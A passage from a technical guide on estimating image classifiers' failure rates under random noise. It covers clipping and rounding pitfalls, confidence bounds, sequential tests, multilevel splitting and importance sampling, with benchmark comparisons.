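Adding noise to a pixel can push its value above 1 (white) or below 0 (black), so most programs clip it to the nearest valid value. Clipping never takes a perturbation out of the ball, but it makes the perturbation smaller. It removes all upward changes to a white pixel and all downward changes to a black one, which is half the changes in each case. In an image that contains only pure black and pure white, clipping therefore halves the average squared change and cuts the L2 size by 29%, from 0.50 to about 0.35. Clipping doesn't affect the noise in a mid-grey image, so two images tested at the same nominal radius can receive quite different amounts of noise.

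Clipping also shifts brightness. L-infinity noise with radius 0.1 makes a pure white area darker by 0.025 on average.

A program can compensate for clipping by first multiplying the noise by a factor η, chosen so that the clipped perturbation has the intended size. Programs usually find η by binary search. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (Rauber and Bethge, 2020) gives a direct calculation that is faster and works for any p-norm. Rescaling also increases the noise in parts of the image that aren't clipped. If half of an image is pure white and the rest is grey, η is about 1.15 for L2, so the grey half receives about 15% more noise than it would without rescaling.

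Under L-infinity, a neater option is to draw each noisy value uniformly between max(0, xᵢ − ε) and min(1, xᵢ + ε). Every valid image in the ball is then equally likely to be drawn.

The right option depends on what the noise represents. A camera sensor also has a maximum reading, so plain clipping is the most realistic choice for sensor noise. Rescaling makes more sense for comparing classifiers at a stated perturbation size.

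### Rounding to 8 bits

If a test program saves noisy images as ordinary files, it rounds every value to one of 256 levels. The L-infinity radius of 0.01 is 2.55 levels, so a change of 2.52 levels is within the limit, but rounding makes it 3 levels, or 0.0118. About 2% of values change by more than 2.5 levels. That is around 60 values per CIFAR image, so practically every saved image lies slightly outside the ball. Using a whole number of levels as the radius avoids this.

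Rounding changes faint L2 noise on larger images more drastically. At an L2 radius of 0.5, values in a 224 by 224 colour image typically change by only a third of a level, so rounding returns about 87% of them to their original values and moves most of the others by a full level. The saved perturbation has an L2 size of about 0.54, slightly larger than intended, and consists of scattered changes instead of a slight change everywhere.

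Some conversions to integers drop the fractional part instead of rounding, which darkens the image by about half a level on average, in addition to the noise. Adding noise directly in 8-bit integers is worse because the numbers wrap around, so 255 plus 3 gives 2 and a white value turns almost black.

If the classifier in the product receives 8-bit images, the test should round pixel values too, and the tester should measure the size of the noise after rounding.

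### Noise in the wrong units

For most networks, the program first normalises the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, by subtracting an average from each colour channel and dividing by the channel's standard deviation. If this standard deviation is 0.25, a noise radius of 0.01 applied after normalisation corresponds to only 0.0025 in pixel values, which is a quarter of the stated radius and less than one brightness level. If the channels have different standard deviations, the radius in pixel values also differs between red, green and blue.

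Clipping to the range from 0 to 1 also has to come before normalisation. Normalised values are negative wherever the image is darker than average, so clipping them erases all detail in those parts. The classifier then makes many errors that the noise did not cause. Images stored with values from 0 to 255 cause the opposite problem, because noise of 0.01 barely changes them.

The simplest protection is to treat normalisation as part of the classifier. The test program then adds noise to pixel values between 0 and 1, clips the noisy values if necessary, and passes the result to the classifier.

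### Reusing one draw

Generating new noise for every image takes time. Siedel and colleagues applied each noise sample to eight images at once, so generating the noise added almost no time to training. Sharing noise does little harm in training because each image is used again with different noise.

Using the same noise draw for several images keeps the estimated failure rate correct on average but makes the result of a single test less certain. With 10,000 images and one draw for every eight images, the test contains only 1,250 different perturbations, and an unusually harmful one can affect eight results. Formulas for error margins usually assume independent draws, so they can make the result look more precise than it is.

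Resetting the random number generator to the same seed before every draw is a more serious mistake. The program then tests the same perturbation of an image 100 times, which provides only one draw's worth of evidence but can be mistaken for much stronger evidence. Comparing two saved perturbations for the same image reveals the problem.

### Noise tools in attack libraries

Foolbox, a Python library of attacks on classifiers, includes several that repeatedly add random noise, so testers do not have to write their own sampler. The L2 versions use Gaussian or uniform noise, each with or without a correction for clipping based on Rauber and Bethge's calculation. The L-infinity version uses uniform noise, and there is no L1 version. By default, the attacks make 100 attempts per image and first check whether the classifier already mislabels the original.

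According to the documentation, every draw has a fixed size. For images this is almost the same as drawing from the ball, because nearly all of the ball's volume lies near its surface. The choice between Gaussian and uniform L2 noise makes more difference. Only Gaussian noise is equally likely to point in any direction. If the uniform version draws each value from an interval and rescales the result, no CIFAR pixel value changes by much more than 0.016 at an L2 size of 0.5, while the largest change under Gaussian noise is typically 0.033.

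With these tools, an attack on an image succeeds if any of the 100 attempts causes an error. If the failure rate q is 1% for every image, the attack succeeds on about 63% of images, so reporting that figure as the failure rate overstates it by a factor of about 63. To estimate q, a tester can run one of Foolbox's single-draw noise attacks many times and calculate the fraction of runs that cause an error.

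CleverHans, another attack library, has a noise attack that picks one allowed perturbation at random. Its documentation calls this "a weak attack" and suggests combining it with others.

### Same radius, different noise

Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so a program has to adjust it to fit within the bound. For an L2 bound of ε, this is easy to do by rescaling. Gaussian noise with standard deviation ε/√d per pixel value, where d is the number of pixel values, has an L2 norm within a few percent of ε on a CIFAR image. Rescaling that norm to exactly ε gives a uniform draw from the surface of the L2 ball.

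For L-infinity the method of cutting matters a great deal. The program can clamp each value, setting anything beyond ±ε to ±ε. It can redraw the values that are too large, or it can shrink the whole perturbation until its largest value equals ε. These are the typical L2 sizes for a CIFAR image at a radius of 0.1, starting from Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1:

| Noise | Typical L2 size |
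|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.20 |
| Gaussian, clamped | 3.98 |
| Gaussian, too-large values redrawn | 2.99 |
| Gaussian, whole perturbation shrunk | 1.5 |
| Gaussian, no limit | 5.54 |

The first three versions stay within the same L-infinity ball, and a tester could call any of them "Gaussian noise with radius 0.1".

PRBench includes a comparison in which this probably matters. Zhang and colleagues measured the probabilistic robustness of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 under uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise. These are the averages in percent for a network with standard training:

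| Radius | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 97.64 | 96.16 | 96.04 |
| 0.08 | 76.19 | 61.88 | 60.98 |
| 0.1 | 61.65 | 44.2 | 43.24 |
| 0.12 | 47.07 | 30.6 | 29.79 |

At a radius of 0.1, replacing uniform with Gaussian noise lowers the result by 17 points. At 0.03, the drop is only 1.48 points, but the failure rate rises from 2.36% to 3.84%, which is 63% more errors.

Zhang and colleagues define the measure so that every perturbation stays within the radius. The published scores are what we would expect if the program draws Gaussian and Laplace noise with a scale equal to the radius, then clamps it to that radius. Clamped Gaussian noise at radius 0.08 has the same L2 size as uniform noise at radius 0.0995, and the scores for Gaussian noise at 0.08 and uniform noise at 0.1 are almost equal (61.88% and 61.65%). Clamped Laplace noise is about 1% larger than clamped Gaussian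 noise, and its scores at 0.08 and 0.1 are about one point lower than the Gaussian scores.

The other methods fit badly. Redrawing or shrinking would make Gaussian noise smaller than uniform noise, so scores should be higher, not lower. Without any limit, Gaussian noise at 0.08 would be as large as uniform noise at 0.139, and the network's score already falls to 47.07% under uniform noise at 0.12. This indirect evidence suggests that most of the gap comes from the amount of noise and very little from the shape of the distribution.

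The results for networks trained on noise are compatible with this. Under uniform noise at radius 0.08, a network trained on uniform noise scored 90.92%, while one trained on Gaussian noise scored 96.22%, which makes sense if the Gaussian noise was stronger. The distribution made little difference for an adversarially trained network. At radius 0.1, it scored 96.59% under uniform noise, 94.5% under Gaussian noise and 94.34% under Laplace noise.

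Testers often use uniform noise when they do not know the real distribution, and this habit has some theoretical support. *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, by Bai, Tempo and Fu, proves that the uniform distribution is optimal under two worst-case criteria for testing a control system whose parameters vary within a box. This result does not make uniform noise a cautious choice for image classifiers, since it caused the fewest failures of the three in PRBench. Existing methods for probabilistic robustness take the distribution as given, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues note in slides for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, so the tester has to pick one and record it. For Gaussian or Laplace noise, the record also needs to include the scale and how the noise was cut to fit the bound, because the radius alone doesn't determine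 how much noise the classifier received.

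## Estimating how often the prediction changes

With a working sampler, a tester can estimate the failure rate q for one image by counting. The steps are:

1. Fix the image, its correct label, the radius and the noise distribution.
2. Choose the number of draws, n.
3. Run the classifier on n independently perturbed copies of the image and count the wrong predictions, k.
4. Report k/n and a confidence bound on q.

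The confidence bound assumes that every draw fails with the same probability q and that no draw affects another, so k follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Even with independent noise, these assumptions can fail slightly, because a prediction can also depend on how the software groups images into batches. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ProCerDCL* on about 100,000 perturbed images. Repeating a batch, shuffling it or replacing half of it never changed a prediction, but running each image alone changed 4 of 25,088 predictions for one network. That hardly matters at a failure rate of 1%, but a tester who wants to show that q is below one in 10,000 should use the same batch size as the product.

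### An exact bound for one image

Suppose 3 of 1,000 draws fail. The estimate of q is 0.3%, but an image with q = 0.5% would also produce three failures or fewer in 26% of such tests, so it would be rash to rule that value out. At q = 0.77%, three or fewer failures would occur in only 5% of tests. The Clopper–Pearson method takes this value as the 95% upper bound. In general, the bound U is the solution of

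Σ C(n, i) · Uⁱ · (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n draws fail. Statistics libraries can compute U directly as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

Statisticians call this bound exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself. The usual textbook approximation, k/n plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable when failures are rare, which is when noise tests need a reliable bound. If no draw fails, the estimated standard error is zero, so the formula gives an upper bound of zero even after a single draw.

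The 95% means that, whatever the true q is, the bound falls below it in at most 5% of tests. To say that q for this image has a 95% chance of being below 0.77%, the tester would also need to assume how likely different values of q were before the test.

Testers should also state whether the bound is one-sided. Software often returns a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With no failures in 100 draws, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 2.95%, and the two-sided interval extends to 3.62%.

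### How many draws to plan for

If no draw fails, the equation reduces to (1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so U is close to 3/n. This is the rule of three: no failures in n draws means that q is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. These are the exact numbers of draws, all without a failure:

| To show that q is below | At 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
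| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

Lowering q increases the number of draws needed much more than raising the confidence level does. At 1,000 predictions a second, 3 million draws take 50 minutes for one image and almost a year for 10,000 images. Estimating the rate of very rare failures therefore requires other methods.

An image needs a failure rate far below the threshold to pass a zero-failure test reliably. With q = 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 draws without a failure. The tester can make the test less harsh by allowing some failures and taking more draws. Each of these plans shows with 95% confidence that q is below 1%:

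| Failures allowed | Draws | Chance that an image with q = 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% |

The tester has to pick one of these rows before the test begins, and trying them in turn shows why.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler formula for the error of the estimate:

P( |k/n − q| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²).

To estimate q within one percentage point at 95% confidence, the tester sets t to 0.01 and the right-hand side to 0.05, which gives n = 18,445. This sample size is enough for any q, so the tester can plan the test without first guessing q.

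The inequality is a poor way to show that q is small, because it has to allow for q = 50%, where k/n varies most from test to test. At q = 1%, k/n varies about a fifth as much. Showing that q is below 1% takes 14,979 draws without a failure using the one-sided version of the inequality, compared with 299 using the exact bound. For 0.1%, it takes about 1.5 million, compared with 2,995.

### Summarising a test set

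Each image in a test set has its own failure rate, q. To summarize the set, testers may report the mean q, the share of images with q below a threshold, or the share of images with no failure in n draws.

The choice can matter more than the classifier. For example, classifier A might have q = 1% on every image, while classifier B always fails on one image in 100 and never on the others.

| | A | B |
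|---|---|---|
| Mean failure rate | 1% | 1% |
| Images with q below 0.5% | 0% | 99% |
| Images with no failure in 100 draws | 37% | 99% |
| Images with no failure in 1,000 draws | 0.004% | 99% |

The mean does not distinguish occasional errors on any image from permanent errors on particular images. On a video camera, A is probably the safer classifier, because its mistakes rarely last, while B will keep misreading the same scene. The mean is still the right figure for predicting the total number of errors, if the images and noise resemble those in use.

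The share of images with no failure is the least useful of these summaries, because it depends on the number of draws, n. An image with q = 0.001 fails at least once in 9.5% of tests with 100 draws, 63% of tests with 1,000 draws and practically all tests with 10,000. A score of "98% of images survived the noise" therefore can't be interpreted without n, and laboratories that use different n can't compare their scores. The mean and the share below a threshold describe the classifier and the noise distribution, and more draws only make those estimates more precise.

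If a tester computes a 95% bound for each of 10,000 images, the expected number of wrong bounds can be as high as 500. To have 95% confidence in all the bounds at once, the tester can divide the 5% error probability by 10,000. Showing that q is below 1% then takes 1,215 draws per image without a failure instead of 299, only about four times as many.

Draws on one image don't measure the failure rate on other images. Suppose a tester takes 1,000 draws on each of 100 randomly chosen images and the classifier is B. There is a 37% chance that B fails on none of the 100 images. In that case, the tester has 100,000 draws without a failure, and treating them as a single sample gives an upper bound of 0.003% on the mean failure rate, which is actually 1%. The number of images tested limits the evidence for a claim about unseen images, so it's better to test many images with few draws each.

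### Images that were wrong before any noise

A classifier mislabels some images even without noise, and the tester has to decide whether to count them. In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues exclude them from the noise scores but include them in accuracy under attack, so the two scores have different denominators. One adversarially trained network has 49.46% accuracy under a particular attack, but this would be 59% if the benchmark counted only the images it labels correctly without noise.

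The choice can even reverse a comparison. PRBench's results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.03 include these two networks (the last column is the product of the other two, and assumes that no image mislabelled without noise passes):

| Training | Clean accuracy | Correctly labelled images with at least 99% robustness | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 89.82% | 85.2% |
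| Adversarial | 83.83% | 98.01% | 82.2% |

The adversarially trained network is eight points ahead on images that each network labels correctly, but three points behind on all images. The first comparison isolates the effect of noise, while the second is closer to what users will experience, since they will also encounter images that the classifier gets wrong.

Zhang and colleagues criticise the code of an earlier training method for including images that were misclassified before noise was added, arguing that being "robustly wrong" is not meaningful robustness. This objection applies to scores that count unchanged predictions, but not to those that count correct labels. One of the two papers they quote in support says that a misclassified image should have a robustness of 0, which would keep the image in the denominator.

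PRBench excludes images that the network misclassifies, so its finding that more than 97% of test samples reach 99% robustness under adversarial training applies only to correctly classified images. For the network with the lowest clean accuracy in that comparison, 73.98%, about 72% of all test images reach that level.

### What 100 draws can show

PRBench takes 100 draws per image at each radius. It reports mean robustness and the share of images whose estimated robustness is at least 90%, 95% or 99%.

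One hundred draws per image are plenty for estimating the mean across images. The standard ResNet-18 labels about 9,500 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so the mean is taken over about 950,000 draws. If the draws are independent, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error for this set of images at 0.14 percentage points with 95% confidence. The gap of 1.48 points between uniform and Gaussian noise at a radius of 0.03 is far too large to be sampling error.

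The share with at least 99% robustness is on weaker ground, because it needs a verdict on every single image. The formula accepts an estimate of exactly 99%, so an image passes with at most one failure in 100. One failure is compatible with q up to 4.7%. Even no failures only bounds q below about 3%. These are the chances that an image passes, and the chances if the protocol took 1,000 draws and allowed ten failures:

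| True q | Passes with 100 draws | Passes with 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | nearly 100% |
| 0.5% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 74% | 58% |
| 2% | 40% | 1% |
| 5% | 4% | nearly 0% |

An image whose failure rate is twice the limit passes 40% of the time. It would still pass 13% of the time if passing required no failures in the sample.

How far this distorts the published share depends on how many images have q near 1%. For the standard network, 89.82% of images passed at 99% and 93.48% at 95%, so 3.66% had an estimated failure rate between 1% and 5%. For the adversarially trained network in the second-to-last table, the figure was 0.72%. This suggests that the test puts a few images in 100 on the wrong side of the limit for the standard network, and fewer for the adversarially trained one. That error is tolerable in a benchmark that compares training methods, but a safety assessor who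 needs to know whether a particular image has a failure rate below 1% should ask for at least 299 draws.

### Why looking early spoils the bound

Stopping a test when the results look good enough raises the chance of wrongly passing an image. Suppose q is exactly 1%, so a claim that q is below 1% is false. A tester who plans 299 draws and allows no failures will wrongly pass the image 5.0% of the time. If one failure appears, the tester extends the test to 473 draws, the number required when one failure is allowed, then if necessary to 628 draws with two failures allowed and 773 with three. Each plan alone has an error probability of at most 5%, but a tester who tries them in order wrongly passes the image 7.6% of the time after two looks, 9.3% after three and 10.7% after four. If the tester kept extending the test in this way without limit, the image would eventually pass.

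Restarting a failed test with a new random seed is worse. If the tester repeats the 299-draw test until it passes, up to ten times, the chance of a false pass is 40%, and reporting only the last run hides the earlier failures.

The fixed-sample bounds do not hold here because their error probability applies to a single look at a number of draws chosen in advance. One remedy is to divide the error probability among the planned looks, which lets the tester stop at any of them and still claim 95% confidence. With four looks, each gets 1.25% instead of 5%, so the first look needs 437 draws without a failure instead of 299. Tests that build in this correction are called sequential tests.

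### Tests that can stop early

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presented the tool PROVERO. The user chooses a threshold θ, a margin η and an error probability δ. According to the paper, PROVERO is guaranteed to return "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ if q is at most θ, and "no" with the same minimum probability if q is above θ + η. If q is between θ and θ + η, either answer is acceptable.

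PROVERO saves draws because it takes little evidence to tell two very different failure rates apart. To distinguish rates of at most θ₁ from rates above θ₂, it takes

N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² · ln(1/δ)

draws and compares k/N with a cut-off between θ₁ and θ₂. It begins with wide intervals on both sides of the threshold. If the answer is unclear, it halves them toward the threshold, and it tests the narrow interval from θ to θ + η last. Each test uses a fixed number of draws and an equal share of δ, so the total error probability stays within the limit.

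In one example the threshold is 10%, the margin is 0.1 percentage points and δ is 1%. Estimating q to that precision with a standard inequality would take more than 55 million draws, but if the true q is 30%, PROVERO can return "no" after 4,246. In experiments, it averaged about 80,000 draws per image on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and about 658,000 at a different threshold on VGG16, a much larger network for photographs. Some cases ended without a verdict, including fewer than 5% of those on MNIST.

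The margin matters as much as the threshold. The MNIST average was obtained with a threshold of 0.01% and a margin of 0.1 percentage points. An image with q = 0.1% is ten times over the threshold but still inside the margin, so PROVERO may return "yes". A "yes" therefore supports only the claim that the failure rate is at most 0.11%. For an image that never fails, a fixed test reaches that conclusion at 99% confidence after 4,185 draws. Baluta and colleagues report 687 times fewer draws than plain estimation, but plain estimation uses many more draws than a yes-or-no question about a small q requires.

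Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, addressed the stopping problem with a version of Hoeffding's inequality that holds at every n simultaneously. With error probability δ, the true rate lies within

ε(n) = √( [0.6 · ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/δ)/1.8] / n )

of the observed rate however the tester decides when to stop. The first term in the brackets pays for the repeated looks, and it grows extremely slowly. PRoA accepts an image when the observed failure rate plus ε(n) is at most a tolerance, which the experiments set at 5%. It rejects the image when the observed rate minus ε(n) is above the tolerance.

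The experiments used rotation, colour changes, blur and similar alterations instead of noise in a norm ball, though the method works with any perturbation a program can draw at random. On four ImageNet classifiers, with an error probability of one in ten billion, PRoA averaged between 2,420 and 9,950 draws per image in the reported cases. It rejects clear failures after few draws but is slow to accept an image, because it relies on Hoeffding's bound, which is loose when q is small. Its formula requires about 6,900 draws to accept an image with no failures, while an exact fixed-sample bound requires 449 for the same tolerance and confidence.

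PRoA also requires more than an unchanged label. It counts a draw as safe only if every class's probability changes by less than half the gap between the two highest probabilities on the clean image. Meeting this condition guarantees the same label, so an acceptance bounds the rate of changed predictions. But the label can also stay the same when the condition fails, so a rejection may come from draws that changed the probabilities without changing the label.

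ProCerDCL, the 2026 tool, mainly checks whether a network still gives the same predictions after a compiler converts it to run faster. Li and colleagues also use it to test a single network's robustness to noise, so they can compare it with PROVERO. ProCerDCL returns "yes" for q ≤ θ, "no" for q > θ + η, and "none" if the evidence supports neither. The probabilities of a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" are each at most δ. With the default threshold of 1% and margin of 0.5 percentage points, an image with q = 1.2% should get "none". PROVERO's guarantee would allow "yes" or "no" for the same image.

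One version of ProCerDCL computes a Clopper–Pearson interval after every draw and divides δ equally among the intervals. With the default δ of 1%, it takes at most 22,105 draws. An image with no failures passes after 1,523 draws, about three times the 459 needed if the interval is computed only once. Another version uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with probability 1 − δ, and usually needs somewhat fewer draws.

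Li and colleagues tested the procedure's error rates by running it 1,000 times at each of 12 known failure rates. It never returned "yes" in 5,000 runs above the margin or "no" in 5,000 runs below the threshold, and it made one wrong decision in the 2,000 runs within the margin. The trade-off was that it often reached no decision near the threshold, where 88% to 100% of runs returned "none". Every run returned the correct answer at half the threshold or less, and at twice θ + η or more.

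### Searching for the largest safe radius

Both PROVERO and ProCerDCL can search for the largest radius at which an image still gets "yes". In these searches, PROVERO needed about 349,000 to 509,000 draws per image and ProCerDCL needed 83,000 to 143,000, a difference of 3.6 to 4.2 times. Part of that gap comes from their different rules for borderline cases. When Li and colleagues made ProCerDCL use PROVERO's looser rule, the factor fell to between 2.3 and 2.4.

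Searching for a radius raises the problem of repeated looks again, because each radius is a new test with its own chance of error. At 99% confidence per radius, a search of up to 22 radii guarantees only 78% confidence overall, and a search of up to 32 guarantees only 68%. Dividing the 1% error probability among the radii restores 99% confidence for the whole search. This took about 1.5 times as many draws and changed the resulting radius by less than 1%, so there is little reason not to do it.

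The result also covers only the radii that the search tested. Failure rates usually rise with the radius, but not always. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the classifier fails only at distances between 1 and 2 from the original. Under uniform noise, q is 50% at a radius of 2 and 5% at a radius of 20. With a threshold of 10%, a search that tested only the radius of 20 could certify the classifier there without detecting the 50% failure rate at a radius of 2.

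Baluta and colleagues proposed the largest passing radius as a measure of robustness that doesn't depend on any particular attack. Across 38 networks, its correlation with the perturbation size that attacks needed to change the prediction averaged about 0.85. Li and colleagues found a lower average correlation, about 0.55, across 24 combinations of network and dataset, and almost none for two ResNets on ImageNet. The radii from random noise were also several times larger than the perturbations that attacks needed, so they cannot be used to estimate the distance to the decision boundary.

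## Estimating failures too rare to appear in ordinary samples

If the failure rate q is 10^-12, a tester who runs 1,000 predictions a second will wait about 32 years on average for the first failure. Rare-event estimators need far fewer predictions because they use the classifier's scores as well as its labels. The draws where the correct class scores only slightly above the others show where failures are likely to be.

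### Multilevel splitting

Webb and colleagues measure how close a perturbed image x′ is to failure with the margin

s(x′) = max (zᵢ − z_c) over all classes i other than c,

where c is the correct class and the z values are logits, the raw scores that a network computes before it turns them into probabilities. The margin is negative while the correct class leads and reaches zero when another class catches up, so q is the probability that s(x′) ≥ 0.

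Their method, adaptive multilevel splitting, has five steps:

1. Draw N perturbed images from the noise distribution and compute their margins.
2. Keep the tenth with the highest margins. The lowest margin among them becomes the level L.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N images again.
4. Move every copy M times by small random steps, never letting its margin fall below L.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero.

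The estimate of q is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_last).

Every factor except the last is 0.1, and the last is the share of images whose margin is zero or more.

The moves in step 4 turn duplicates into new samples, but they must not distort the noise distribution. For uniform noise, the program proposes a small step in a random direction. It accepts the step if the new image is still in the norm ball and has a margin of at least L, and otherwise keeps the current image. These moves form a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each image depends only on the previous one. After enough moves, the images spread evenly over the part of the ball with margins of at least L. For other noise distributions, the program also rejects some of the steps that lead to less likely perturbations.

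With q = 10^-12, the product reaches q after 12 levels. Using 10,000 images and making 1,000 moves per image at each level takes 120 million model calls, or 33 hours at 1,000 predictions a second. If the moves produced perfectly independent samples, the standard error would be about 10% of q. Plain sampling would need about 93 trillion draws for the same precision.

When q is exactly zero, the level never reaches zero and the procedure would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it when the running estimate falls below a chosen cut-off, and return zero. A tester should report this result as "below the cut-off".

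### How the estimates compared with known answers

The first experiment used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could fail and the other 328 could not. Splitting classified all 500 correctly. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed eight of the 172 that could fail. A typical splitting run took three seconds, while plain sampling took about three minutes.

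Webb and colleagues tested a network with two hidden layers of 256 units on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a DenseNet with about two million parameters on CIFAR-100. Their estimates agreed with plain sampling where failures were common enough for plain sampling to find them. Each DenseNet estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, compared with about an hour for five million plain draws. At smaller radii, plain sampling could not check the estimates, but they did settle as the number of moves increased. CIFAR-10 needed more moves than MNIST.

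In another experiment they set the cut-off at about 10^-109 and compared splitting with a proof method on 50 MNIST images. The proof method gives a lower limit on the share of images with no failure in the ball, and splitting gives an upper limit, because an image can pass even if its ball contains a few failures. At radii of 0.2 and 0.3, the proof method ran out of memory but splitting still returned estimates.

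Even with a cut-off of 10^-109, a classifier can pass and still be open to attack. An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, so a box half as wide as the noise box in each dimension has only 10^-236 of its volume, and the classifier could fail everywhere in that smaller box and still pass.

### Fewer model calls and a stated error rate

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turns splitting into a yes-or-no test. The user chooses a critical failure rate and the highest acceptable probability of certifying an image whose failure rate q exceeds it. At each iteration, the program discards only the noisy image with the lowest margin, replaces it with a copy of another, and moves the copy. The program certifies the original image if it completes a set number of iterations before all the noisy images are failures.

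The required number of iterations grows logarithmically as the critical rate falls. With two images and a 1% error probability, a test needs 64 iterations for a critical rate of 10^-10 and 167 for 10^-30. At 40 moves per iteration, these tests take at most about 2,600 and 6,700 model calls.

Tit and colleagues report that their test needs four orders of magnitude less computation than Webb's method, but they compare single iterations, and their test needs more iterations. For a failure rate q of 10^-10, the typical settings they quote imply about 3,200 calls for their test and 10 million for Webb's, a factor of about 3,000. Their test also gives much less information about the size of q. With only two images and the same q, a run that continues until it finds failures typically returns an estimate near 10^-14. The average over many runs is correct only because a few of them return much larger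 values.

On ImageNet, with a critical rate of 10^-15 and 20 moves per iteration, the test averaged 1,037 to 1,537 calls per image. At an L-infinity radius of 0.02, it certified 81% of the images that a ResNet50 had labelled correctly, and at 0.06 it certified 59%.

Tit and colleagues also ran the test on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, and compared the results with formal verification. The verifier found 112 cases in which the required property did not hold. The test certified nine of them, even though its critical rate was 10^-50, and ten repeat runs gave the same decisions. Tit and colleagues attribute this to the critical rate still being too high. If so, the failure regions must be extremely small, because these networks have five inputs and a cube with 10^-50 of the volume has sides 10^-10 of the input range. The chains may instead have missed a larger failure region,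 and the repeat runs can't rule this out.

The stated error probability is exact only if every replacement image is an independent sample from the region above the current level. When Markov chains generate the replacements, it holds only in the limit of infinitely many moves, and twenty or forty moves may be far from that limit. The proposed steps must also be able to reach every part of the space.

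### Using gradients to find failures faster

Most random steps in an image with thousands of pixel values hardly change the margin. The gradient of the margin shows which changes bring the image closer to failure, and *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) uses it to guide the steps.

A hard cut at a level gives the sampler no gradient to follow, so this method replaces the levels with smooth weights. Each perturbed image gets the weight exp(−βV), where V is the amount by which the correct class leads, or zero if the image is a failure. At β = 0 all images count equally. As β grows, failures make up a larger share of the total weight. The method raises β in stages and multiplies the estimate at each stage by the average factor by which the weights change. Between stages it gives each image a random velocity, moves it for several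 steps using the gradient, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that preserves the weighted distribution.

They compared this with Webb's splitting on one image in each of four settings, using uniform L-infinity noise:

| Network | Radius | Reference failure rate | Result with Webb's splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small MNIST network | 0.15 | 2.7 × 10^-16 | Too low until it used at least 500 moves per level |
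| Small MNIST network | 0.18 | 1.7 × 10^-7 | Too low with few moves, then closer |
| MobileNetV2 (ImageNet) | 0.13 | 3.2 × 10^-11 | Tended to be too low, especially with few moves |
| ResNet18 (ImageNet) | 0.01 | 1.1 × 10^-8 | Zero, even with many images and moves |

The gradient method needed only about five to ten moves per stage in the first setting, and its estimates varied much less between runs. Budgets in that comparison ranged from roughly 20,000 model calls to a few million, counting each gradient as two. Webb and colleagues had used up to 1,000 moves on MNIST, so the first two rows do not overturn their results. The ResNet18 row is more worrying, because a tester could easily mistake an estimate of zero for evidence that the classifier is very robust.

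The reference rates came from long runs of the gradient method itself. On MNIST, the other methods converged to the same values, which supports those rates. Plain sampling could have provided an independent check on the rate of 1.7 × 10^-7, since Webb and colleagues took five billion samples with a slightly larger network in about 20 minutes.

These results also raise doubts about the 2021 certification rates. With ten moves per stage, a version of the new method that used ordinary random steps, like those in the 2021 test, clearly underestimated the failure rate on MobileNetV2. Chains that move too little make a classifier look safer than it is. The comparison is indirect, though, because the two procedures use their moves differently.

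The method requires a classifier with gradients, so it doesn't work on random forests. Its estimates converge to q as the number of images grows, but Tit and colleagues give no error bound for a finite number.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws perturbations from a distribution in which failures are common, then corrects for this by weighting each failure by p/r. Here p is the failure's probability density under the real noise, and r is its density under the sampling distribution. The estimate of q is the sum of these weights divided by the number of draws.

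Importance sampling can be very efficient when the tester knows where the failures are. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and the decision boundary is flat and 7.03 standard deviations away, so the failure probability q is 10^-12. If the tester shifts the centre of the noise onto the boundary, half of the draws fail, and about 800 draws are enough to estimate q with a relative standard error of 10%.

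Suppose there is also a failure region five standard deviations away on the opposite side. The true rate is then about 3 × 10^-7, but almost no shifted draws will land there. The program still reports 10^-12, with a small standard error.

A tester who doesn't know the direction might try stronger noise instead. With 3,072 pixel values, increasing the standard deviation by only 10% makes the weights so uneven that the average of their squares is about 10^20 times the square of their average, and a few draws determine the whole estimate. Webb and colleagues rejected importance sampling because it scales poorly with dimension.

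### Fitting a curve to confidence scores

In *RoMA*, Levy and Katz (2021) estimate the failure rate without searching for failures. For each perturbed image, they record the highest confidence the network gives to any incorrect label. They then fit a normal distribution to these scores and calculate how much of it lies above a threshold, which they set at 60% in their experiments.

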